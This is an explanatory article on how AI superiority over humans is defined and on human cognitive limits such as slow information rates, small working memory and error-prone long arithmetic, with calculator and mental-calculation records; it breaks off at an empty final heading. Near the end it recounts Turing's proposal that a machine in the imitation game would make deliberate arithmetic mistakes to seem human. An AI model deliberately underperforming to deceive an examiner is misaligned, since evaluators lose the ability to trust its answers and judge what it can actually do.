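# Human cognitive limits and AI advantage: superiority at single tasks and superiority overall

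## Being better at one task and being better overall

A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but it can do nothing else. Artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, has produced many systems that are nearly as specialized. One plays chess better than the world champion and another predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, but neither is useful outside its own task. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text and can do a much wider range of tasks. But they also combine skills well beyond the human range with mistakes that few people would make.

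Such cases raise the questions of whether a system can be far better than people at a few skills without being better overall, and whether a system that is better overall must be better at every skill. The calculator shows that a machine can be far better at one skill without being better overall. It is less clear how to judge a machine with twenty such skills, or one that outdoes people at most of what they do but still miscounts the objects in a picture. Forecasts of AI often run into this difficulty because "human-level" and "superhuman" can describe either overall ability or ability at every task, and a machine may reach one level long before the other.

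### Three kinds of superiority

Narrow superiority means being better than humans at one task or a small group of tasks. General superiority means being better across a wide range of tasks taken together, though not necessarily at each one. Dominance is stricter and means being at least as good as humans at every task and better at one or more. If m(t) is the machine's score at a task t and h(t) is the human's, dominance requires m(t) ≥ h(t) for every t, and m(t) > h(t) for at least one.

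Three tasks and some made-up marks out of 100 are enough to pull these apart.

| Task | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large numbers | 10 | 100 |
| Summarising a report | 70 | 20 |
| Planning a journey | 80 | 10 |

The machine has only narrow superiority, in multiplication. The person wins two of the three tasks and has the higher average (about 53 against 43), so the person is better overall, but does not dominate the machine, which is better at multiplication. Now suppose engineers improve the machine until it scores 75 at summarising and 60 at planning. It then wins two of the three tasks and averages 78, which gives it general superiority over this person. It still does not dominate, because the person is better at planning journeys. To dominate, it would need to score at least 80 at planning, which would match the person's score.

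The allowance for ties matters because people can already do some tasks optimally. *Relative ability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, grades performance within a single domain on a scale from "strictly infrahuman" to "optimal", and gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a person can play optimally after a little training. No machine can do better than draw against such a player, so a definition that required winning at every task would exclude every possible machine. In arithmetic, by contrast, a computer can be billions of times faster than a person. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance is a task's headroom, and in tic-tac-toe it is zero. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, accordingly requires a superintelligence to be either far better than all humans or at least optimal in every cognitive domain.

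Dominance also has a formal version in game theory. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) counts a general-purpose program as superhuman only if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game and the human outperforms it in none. A player outperforms an opponent by having the higher expected payoff however many times they repeat the contest, with the two swapping roles so that neither benefits from moving first. Ismail also requires that experts not judge the program's strategy below average in any game, because in games where both sides can gain, a program that beats one rational opponent may not do well among people of many types.

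Much of the confusion over "human-level AI" comes from mixing two meanings of the phrase. In the stricter one, the machine is at least as good as a human at every mental skill. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, observed that the first such machine will be much better than a human at many of these skills, because skills improve at different rates and the faster ones will be far ahead by the time the slowest reaches human level. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, gave the example of arithmetic, at which a "human-level" AI built that year would have been far better than a human. In the looser meaning, which AI Impacts also considered, the machine is "competitive with a human" but has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. AI Impacts found this meaning hard to define precisely. Market value is not a good measure, because a company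 may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, and a microscope has none of the abilities that make people interested in human-level AI.

According to AI Impacts, two surveys of experts, in 2016 and 2022, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding jobs such as jury service where being human is itself the advantage. Read literally, this definition is stricter than dominance because it doesn't allow ties and adds a condition on price.

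### Which humans, and how many

A claim that a program is "better than humans" needs to specify which humans. The usual candidates are the median adult, the best expert and a large organised group, and the same result can support different conclusions depending on the choice. The forum post *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of CheXNet, a program for detecting pneumonia that in 2017 did better than three of the four radiologists its makers compared it with. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program was better than 99% of humanity. It was also better than roughly three quarters of radiologists, if a sample of four is representative, but worse than the best of them.

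Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind have used all three baselines in different papers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and scores a system by the percentage of those people it outperforms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) counts only adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate speakers. The two baselines can give very different results for any specialised skill. Most adults cannot translate a sentence of Finnish, so a poor translation program would outperform most adults but might rank below every Finnish translator.

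Percentiles are also limited because they measure how many people a system beats, but not by how much. In arithmetic, for example, a human prodigy who is slightly better than everyone else and a calculator that is enormously better would both be at the top of the scale.

Organised groups are a harder baseline to define because their abilities are uneven too. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, avoids this problem by defining the performance of a "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated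 group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. If a task calls for one person to talk, the group sends one person. This collective is never worse than its best member at any task, which makes it a much more demanding baseline than any real company.

### With tools and without

A person using a calculator multiplies about as accurately as the calculator does, and is slower mainly because pressing the keys takes time. The calculator's great advantage is therefore over people working without tools. Comparing it with people who use tools gives a different ranking, and neither comparison is the right one for all purposes.

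The same choice arises for the machine. Developers surround a language model with a harness of standing instructions, a search engine, a means of running code, and sometimes access to other AI systems. The model's scores depend on that harness, and Burnell and colleagues compare the result to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and partly because people don't use the bare model. But some tests then no longer measure what they were meant to. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web searching once the system can search. At a minimum, they require that the human participants get the same tools as the machine.

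Morris and colleagues leave open whether AI should be compared with people who have tools or people who don't, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For self-driving cars, they see little use in a comparison with someone driving without any modern safety aids, since the realistic alternative is a person in a car that already has some. That seems right for decisions about deployment, but unaided performance is the relevant measure for understanding where human weaknesses come from.

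Tools also make human performance what Genewein and colleagues call a moving target, because people become more capable with better technology, education and textbooks. Taken to the extreme, this argument makes superintelligence impossible by definition, because humans could first build a superintelligence and then use it to do any task, so no machine would ever exceed what humans can do. Genewein and colleagues therefore use a fixed standard for comparison. It consists of hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture available in 2010. A superintelligence must beat such groups reliably, and do so at least about ten times faster.

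Any fixed date would stop the target from moving, and 2010 also rules out the trick of building the superintelligence first. A fixed date still doesn't provide a measurement, since nobody can assemble the group and run the contest. Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without a date, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. *Relative ability* has a similar grade for single domains, "efficient", and puts chess programs at about that level in 2016. Genewein and colleagues set the idea aside for general intelligence because it could raise the bar considerably, as humans can amplify their own abilities with AI, and because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. People would still be needed to direct the system's abilities towards things they find worthwhile.

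### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's 1998 paper defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms even the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The more familiar definition comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires more than a narrow advantage over humans, but it allows exceptions in a few domains.

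Bostrom distinguished this from superiority at single tasks. He wrote in the same book that machines and animals already outperform humans in narrow domains, as bats do at interpreting sonar signals, calculators at arithmetic and chess programs at chess. He expected the list to grow. But he held that a further set of profound issues arises only with machines that have enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board.

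Morris and colleagues turned the distinction into a grid in 2023. The rows rank performance from Level 0 ("No AI"), through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to Level 5, where a system outperforms all humans. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, and the chess engine Stockfish are at Level 5 in the narrow column. Calculator software is at Level 0 in the same column, even though no human can match it, because Morris and colleagues did not consider it AI. The only AI systems in the general column at the time were early chatbots, at Level 1. Levels 2 to 5 were empty, with Level 5 reserved for artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues thought a general system would have to pass a very high share of tests to earn a level, but probably not 100%, since individual humans also have uneven abilities and still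 count as generally intelligent.

Genewein and colleagues build on that grid. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Because existing models are already superhuman in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at the board game Go, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. The two definitions therefore differ in breadth and in the human baseline, which is an ordinary individual for AGI and thousands of specialists working together for superintelligence. A system at expert level on all tasks, but no higher, would fall between them.

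Burnell and colleagues come closer to dominance. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and describe one system that scores above the human median on all ten and another that reaches the 99th percentile on each. Even the stronger system might not dominate on every task, since a high overall score for memory can hide very poor performance on a particular kind of remembering. They would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from the stronger profile, because no practical sample captures the full range of what people can do.

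The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence describes anything real. They expect AI to keep what others call a jagged profile, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the human one. They think humans will probably keep outperforming even very capable machines at some tasks as long as the two are built differently. A bizarre error at one task would then be weak evidence against a system's general ability, just as optical illusions are weak evidence against ours. Their main objection is that there is no neutral way to combine all possible tasks into one score. This is a serious problem for general superiority, which requires some such weighting, but it doesn't affect narrow superiority or dominance, which compare performance one task at a time.

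They also object that "human-level" measures intelligence by one species' abilities, and so gives little weight to what that species does badly. For example, they say people have very limited working memory, need a lot of time and attention to do arithmetic, can't do two things at once when both need deliberate thought, and quickly lose skills and facts they once had.

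## Why the human mind is slow, forgetful and error-prone at some tasks

The weaknesses on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's list have different causes, and practice can overcome some of them but not others. Most of them appear at once when a person multiplies two large numbers without paper. The person thinks slowly, can't keep all the figures in mind, and can get the wrong answer because of a single mistake.

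### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so this rate is like choosing one of about 1,000 equally likely options (2¹⁰ = 1,024) every second.

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a person's next action is. If action i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The result depends on how finely one measures actions, since recording a finger's position to the nearest micron would distinguish far more movements than most tasks require. Zheng and Meister therefore fix a task and count only the differences that matter to it. For a typist, they count which key is struck and treat millisecond differences in timing as noise.

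An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit, and the rate is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on that predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to type random characters.

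The limit might lie in the fingers, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. One record attempt took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be an unlikely coincidence if hand speed were the limit.

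Memorising a shuffled deck of cards gives a similar rate. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the 2018 record holder, who learned one in 12.74 seconds, took in 17.7 bits per second. Zheng and Meister put professional players of the video game StarCraft at 10 bits per second, rising to 16.7 at the height of a battle if each of 1,000 actions a minute is worth one bit. Rates are lower in simpler laboratory tasks. People pressing the key that matches a flashing lamp manage about 5 bits per second, and *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) reports a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second for the process that selects what reaches the conscious mind.

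The senses take in information far faster than behaviour expresses it. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single cone, one of the eye's daylight receptors, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The ratio is smaller at the optic nerve, which carries the signal out of the eye. Zheng and Meister put its rate at 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an estimate, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas, of about 10 million bits per second, which is still a million times the rate of behaviour.

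### What the number leaves out

Some of the rates in Zheng and Meister's table are well above 10 bits per second: 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The speech figure comes from a comparison of 17 languages and includes much of the redundancy excluded from the typing figure. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds but only about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister also get 13 for listening to a talk at 160 words a minute.

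The object-recognition figure comes from an experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Most could name two of them. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. This rate counts only the viewing time, not the time people took to answer. The reading figure is harder to dismiss, because readers take in 7 to 9 letters each time their eyes pause, about four times a second. The evidence therefore supports a range of roughly 3 to 50 bits per second better than a universal constant of 10, though the difference is small compared with a factor of a million.

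A more basic objection is that the measure ignores most of what the nervous system does. In a published comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

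Jiang (2026) also argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes precise coordination of grip, joints, muscles and touch, yet the measure includes only the decision about which face to turn. Jiang adds that the existing estimates all come from behaviour, so they don't show whether people form plans faster than they can act on them. These objections matter a great deal for walking or catching a ball, but much less for arithmetic and memorising, which are deliberate.

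### One line of thought at a time

A shortage of neurons does not explain the slowness. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce the simple decisions that monkeys make in perception experiments. A fruit fly steers, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister also reject the idea that neurons are too noisy to be efficient, because individual neurons are remarkably precise.

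Deliberate thought may be slow largely because it is serial, handling one task at a time, whereas the retina works in parallel, processing a million patches of the image at once. When two tasks compete, people have to delay the second, an effect called the psychological refractory period. A guest at a party can follow only one conversation, although following many would be more useful, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. Nobody has identified the part of the brain that imposes this limit.

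Zheng and Meister's best guess is that people pursue one train of thought at a time because of how brains evolved. The earliest nervous systems probably steered an animal towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction, so it had no use for a brain that pursued several paths together. Abstract thought may have inherited this design. This is plausible, but it leaves open which circuits impose the limit. The limit may also have exceptions. Djajapranata (2026), in *The Neuroscience of Multitasking*, a Georgetown University article, reports new research showing that people can truly multitask, which neuroscientists had long thought impossible. Even so, two tasks at once would be far fewer than the million signals the retina handles in parallel.

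### A few items in mind

Working memory is the information a person can hold in mind and use at a given moment. *Artificial Stupidity*, in a survey of human processing limits, repeats the usual figure for its capacity, which is seven items, plus or minus two. The figure comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller drew on experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it in order. They managed about nine binary digits or about five short words, even though a word carries much more information than a binary digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of "chunks", units that a person already knows, rather than the amount of information. One experimenter trained himself to translate groups of binary digits into single numbers, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

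In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks, based on experiments that kept people from grouping the items or rehearsing them silently. In one, Luck and Vogel showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then showed them again about a second later, sometimes with one colour changed. People almost always noticed the change with up to three squares, but did increasingly worse with four or more. People can repeat about seven items, Miller's estimate, when they can group or rehearse them, so Cowan's estimate is closer to how much short-term memory itself can hold.

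Long multiplication needs more room than that. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, gives 317 × 913 as an example of a calculation that most people cannot do in their heads. By the school method, 317 × 3 is 951 and 317 × 10 is 3,170, for a running total of 4,121. That leaves 317 × 900. Partway through that row, after working out 9 × 7 = 63 and 9 × 1 + 6 = 15, the person must remember:

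- the number 317 and the multiplier 9
- the running total, 4,121
- the two digits already finished, 5 and 3
- the carried 1

This makes 11 digits, or five chunks if 317, 4,121 and the finished pair each count as one. The person must also keep track of which column comes next. Even five chunks is above Cowan's limit. On paper, the person only has to remember the carry. The answer is 289,421. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is far harder, since the method takes 100 single-digit multiplications and the running total can grow to 20 digits. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, uses this as an example of a task the human intellect is not adapted to.

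Long-term memory has plenty of room but fills slowly. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 50 terabytes. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which is under a ten-thousandth of those 50 terabytes.

### Small errors in long chains

If a person makes a mistake at each step with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, and a 13% chance of completing 200. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes perhaps 200 steps, including the additions. To get the answer right nine times out of ten, the person would have to average no more than about one mistake in every 1,900 steps.

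Checking work reduces errors. If a second look catches nine in ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. But the person has to redo much of the work at a few bits per second, and a checker who shares the original misunderstanding may repeat the error.

In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π, which he had calculated by hand over several years. Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that a single mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. Small mistakes do less damage in most everyday tasks. A walker who missteps slightly feels it and adjusts with the next step, so the error doesn't spread. Someone calculating by hand gets no such warning, because a wrong digit looks just like a right one.

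### Moravec's paradox

The same brain that struggles with 317 × 913 can recognise a face or cross a rocky field with no apparent effort. The roboticist Moravec had seen the reverse in machines. In the early 1970s, programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen. But even the most advanced programs for controlling robots needed hours to locate some toy-sized blocks and lift them off a table. They often failed, which made them much worse at this than a six-month-old child. Moravec's paradox, as it is now known, is the observation that reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard, the opposite of what people expect.

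Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is poorly organised for it. People don't notice how good they are at seeing because everyone else, and most animals, can do it too. They didn't notice how bad they were at arithmetic because, until computers arrived, they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

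In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimated the gap between the brain's computing power and its speed at arithmetic. Circuits in the retina detect edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take over a billion instructions per second. Scaling up by weight, Moravec estimated about 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain, which he called a "risky extrapolation". Yet a person doing a sum processes about one digit a second, using tens of billions of neurons that are not built for the job. If those neurons could be rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would outperform early computers a millionfold.

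In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec illustrated the idea with a metaphor that Yampolskiy quotes at length. He described human competence as a landscape whose height represents how good people are at each task. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Everyone lives on the mountaintops, but the rest of the terrain takes great effort to reach, and only a few people work each patch. Improving computers are like a rising flood that had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. He predicted that it would cover the peaks within another half century. Computers are now overtaking people at theorem proving. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts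 that an AI system produced in one batch, many of them with computer-checkable proofs.

Moravec fitted the evolutionary explanation to results he already knew, which weakens it. Better evidence comes from pairs of tasks that make similar demands on memory but differ in how useful they were to our ancestors. Chollet describes one such pair, in which people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, their performance collapses and they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Both tasks use the same points and require remembering the same amount, but a walking animal gains from short routes and has no reason to look for long ones.

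### What training can remove

Human weaknesses at mental tasks have at least three causes. The first is the brain's fixed organisation, which lets people hold only a few chunks of information in mind and follow one line of thought at a time. The second is that evolution never shaped any part of the brain for the task, and the third is lack of practice. All three make long multiplication hard for people.

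Practice removes the third cause by definition, and it can also do a lot to make up for lack of selection. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for reading. Yet Xie and Alanwar report that learning to read creates an area of the visual cortex that responds selectively to written words, and that most of the changes appear even in people who learn as adults. Reading is among the fastest human activities on Zheng and Meister's list. It builds on vision and speech, which evolution did shape, whereas column arithmetic has fewer evolved abilities to build on.

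Such rewiring has limits. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, also quoted by Yampolskiy, describes an untested thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a fixed but random order. No information would be lost, but LeCun argues that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well, even if the surgery were done in infancy, because its connections are mostly local and rely on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

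Training mostly helps people work around the brain's hardware limits. Memory champions imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the route, which turns an unnatural task into one that resembles navigation. This method lets them memorise a deck of cards in under 13 seconds, far faster than an untrained person could, but their information rate is still within a factor of two of a typist's. Similarly, the man who could repeat 40 binary digits had learned to pack more digits into each chunk, but he could not remember many more chunks.

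### What digital machines escape

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. Most correspond to a human limit.

| Human limit | What training can do | Digital advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A few bits per second in and out | Raise the rate somewhat | Input and output speed |
| One line of thought | Make some steps automatic | Internal processing speed, through faster steps or more of them in parallel |
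| About four chunks in mind, and slow memorising | Build larger chunks | Working memory capacity and memorisation |
| Each person must learn a skill from the beginning | Shorten the learning | Lossless replication |
| People pass on experience through speech and writing | Improve the teaching | High-bandwidth sharing of experience |

People read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar, so a 100,000-word book takes about seven hours. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds. An AI system can also be copied, program and learned knowledge together, which has no human equivalent. Identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them. Sharing is limited, however, because a record of someone else's actions is sometimes not enough for learning how to make decisions.

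The sixth advantage is that a program can move to a faster or more efficient computer, whereas a person cannot switch brains. Reliability should be added to the list for long calculations, because digital circuits make so few errors that a chain of billions of steps normally comes out right. These are all properties of the machinery, and a program may make poor use of them.

Slowness may also have benefits. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people can process far more information internally than they can take in or put out. Because they can exchange so little, they have to build detailed models of the world and of each other, and to think in a hierarchy of abstractions. The word "car" takes only a few bytes, which is enough because the listener already knows what a car is. A machine with a fast connection could send a photograph of the car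 instead, and so might never develop the concept.

Genewein and colleagues think that training on human data passes on human abstractions to some extent, but are unsure whether this is enough. Xie and Alanwar attribute the speed and compression of language to the slowness of human thought, but they think a shared code exists because minds are separate and can only communicate through noisy signals. Their account suggests that much faster minds would still need something like words, unless they could share their memories directly.

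## How far calculators exceed people at arithmetic

Reliability and speed are the digital advantages that matter most for arithmetic. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured computing performance against a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. By this measure, performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion from the age of manual calculation to 2006.

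### Measuring the gap

The first commercial machines were only a little faster than people. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a test in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. This sixfold advantage comes from sales material, and it compares a person working by hand with a person using a machine, since the clerk still had to press every key.

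Slow number entry could even cancel out the machine's advantage. Nordhaus recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo between an abacus champion and the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus champion won four of the five rounds, adding 50 numbers of three to six digits in an average of 75 seconds, compared with 120 for the operator.

Machines became far more powerful once they were electronic. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine had about 18 units of computer power in 1900–1939, 118,000 in the 1950s and 839 billion in 2000–2006.

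Nordhaus linked several tests because no single one suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For computers from then until about 1975, he used a formula combining speed, memory and word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once). For later computers, he used benchmark programs, which include chess, word processing and pollution simulations.

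The range from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion mostly reflects different definitions of improvement. In Nordhaus's results, speed rose about 2 trillion times. The inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell further, by a factor of 7 trillion, because an hour of personal computer time costs less than an hour of a clerk's time did in 1850. Relative to wages, the cost fell by a factor of 73 trillion, because pay rose about tenfold. Nordhaus warns that the data from before 1945 are crude, with some estimates for the same machine differing threefold, but an error of that size hardly matters when the total improvement is in the trillions.

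Ratings based on a long chain of tests could still diverge from actual performance at arithmetic. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. Applying a formula of Moravec's to the results gave the Dell a rating of 470 billion units, close to the 410 billion from the chained tests.

The Dell added a trillion pairs of five-digit numbers in 315 seconds, about 22 billion times as fast as a person who takes 7 seconds per pair. Moravec's formula gives a higher figure, in the trillions, because it also counts memory and word length and so measures computing power in general, not just speed at simple sums.

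### Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers

The gap is wider for longer numbers. By the school method, multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 5 × 5 = 25 products of single digits. Nordhaus's 80 seconds therefore allow 3.2 seconds for each product, including the carrying and adding. Two 1,000-digit numbers need a million products:

1,000,000 × 3.2 s = 3,200,000 s ≈ 37 days

The 37-day estimate assumes that the person never eats or sleeps. At eight hours a day, the job would take 111 days. The answer would also be wrong, because at one error per thousand steps the person would make about 1,000 errors. The chance of making none would be less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Doing the calculation twice would expose most of the errors, but it would take another 37 days of nonstop work and leave about 2,000 errors to trace across the two copies.

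A phone today typically handles 64 binary digits at a time, or about 19 decimal digits. A 1,000-digit number fills 52 blocks of 64 binary digits, so multiplying two such numbers by the school method takes 52 × 52 = 2,704 multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, a plausible rate for a phone, this takes about 3 millionths of a second. The phone is roughly a trillion times faster than the person, and its answer is almost certain to be correct.

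According to the essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. By the arithmetic above, a person multiplying without rest for 80 years would finish about 790 pairs, while the phone would finish about 370,000 in a second, so the claim would hold even if the phone were a hundred times slower.

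### The best human calculators

Nordhaus's unit is based on someone with no special talent. Aaryan Shukla, a teenager from India, has twice won the Mental Calculation World Cup and practises for five or six hours a day (Infobae, 2026, *La historia de Aaryan Shukla, el joven de India*). On one day in December 2024, aged 14, he multiplied ten pairs of five-digit numbers in 51.69 seconds and ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds. Both times are records, listed by Guinness World Records in *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 5-digit numbers (set of 10)* and *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*.

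The website *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* sets out the rules for such attempts. A computer picks the numbers at random, the clock runs through all ten problems, and a single wrong answer invalidates the attempt. The contestant may write down only the answers.

The same site lists the feats of Johann Dase, a nineteenth-century German who multiplied much longer numbers in his head, though not under modern rules. Dividing each calculation time by the number of digit products makes the performances comparable.

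| Who | Digits in each number | Time for one multiplication | Time per digit product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's standard person | 5 | 80 s | 3.2 s |
| Shukla | 5 | 5.2 s | 0.21 s |
| Shukla | 8 | 15.5 s | 0.24 s |
| Dase | 8 | 54 s | 0.84 s |
| Dase | 20 | 6 min | 0.90 s |
| Dase | 100 | 8¾ hours | 3.15 s |
| Phone (estimate) | 1,000 | 0.000003 s | 0.000000000003 s |

Shukla is about 15 times as fast as the standard person at five-digit multiplication. A five-digit number fits into one of the phone's blocks, so the phone needs only one multiplication, which takes a billionth of a second. That makes it 80 billion times as fast as the standard person and 5 billion times as fast as Shukla.

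Even a gifted calculator like Dase slowed down as the numbers grew. He took more than three times as long to multiply each pair of digits when working with 100-digit numbers as with 20-digit numbers, probably because he had much more to keep in mind. At 100 digits, he was hardly faster per pair than the standard person is at five digits.

Records are still improving, though more slowly. The eight-digit record fell from 13 minutes in 2006 to under four and a half minutes by 2010, but took another 14 years to reach Shukla's time. Shakuntala Devi reportedly beat his pace in 1980, when she multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. Guinness accepted the record but later added that some experts refused to believe it because it was so far beyond what anyone else had done under supervision. Even if it was genuine, it would barely change the comparison with a phone.

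People with exceptional talent can still beat people with calculators. Live Science reported in *14-year-old known as 'the human calculator' breaks 6 math world records* that Shukla worked faster than most people can key in the digits. This is clearly true of addition. He added 100 four-digit numbers in 30.9 seconds, and matching that time on a calculator would take about 500 key presses, or 16 a second. It is doubtful for multiplying two eight-digit numbers, which needs only 18 key presses and took him over 15 seconds.

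Practice can also make up for talent when the numbers are small. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes a contest that the psychologist Alfred Binet held in the 1890s between a calculating prodigy and four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris. The best cashier won at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four at problems with more digits.

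The machine's advantage at arithmetic was already familiar by 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game", in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. Some critics objected that a few sums would be enough to identify the machine, which would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy".

Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the interrogator gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing thought a person pretending to be a machine would fail immediately because their arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Accurate arithmetic would identify the machine, but it wouldn't help the machine with the interrogator's other questions,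 such as a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge.

### What happens inside a calculator

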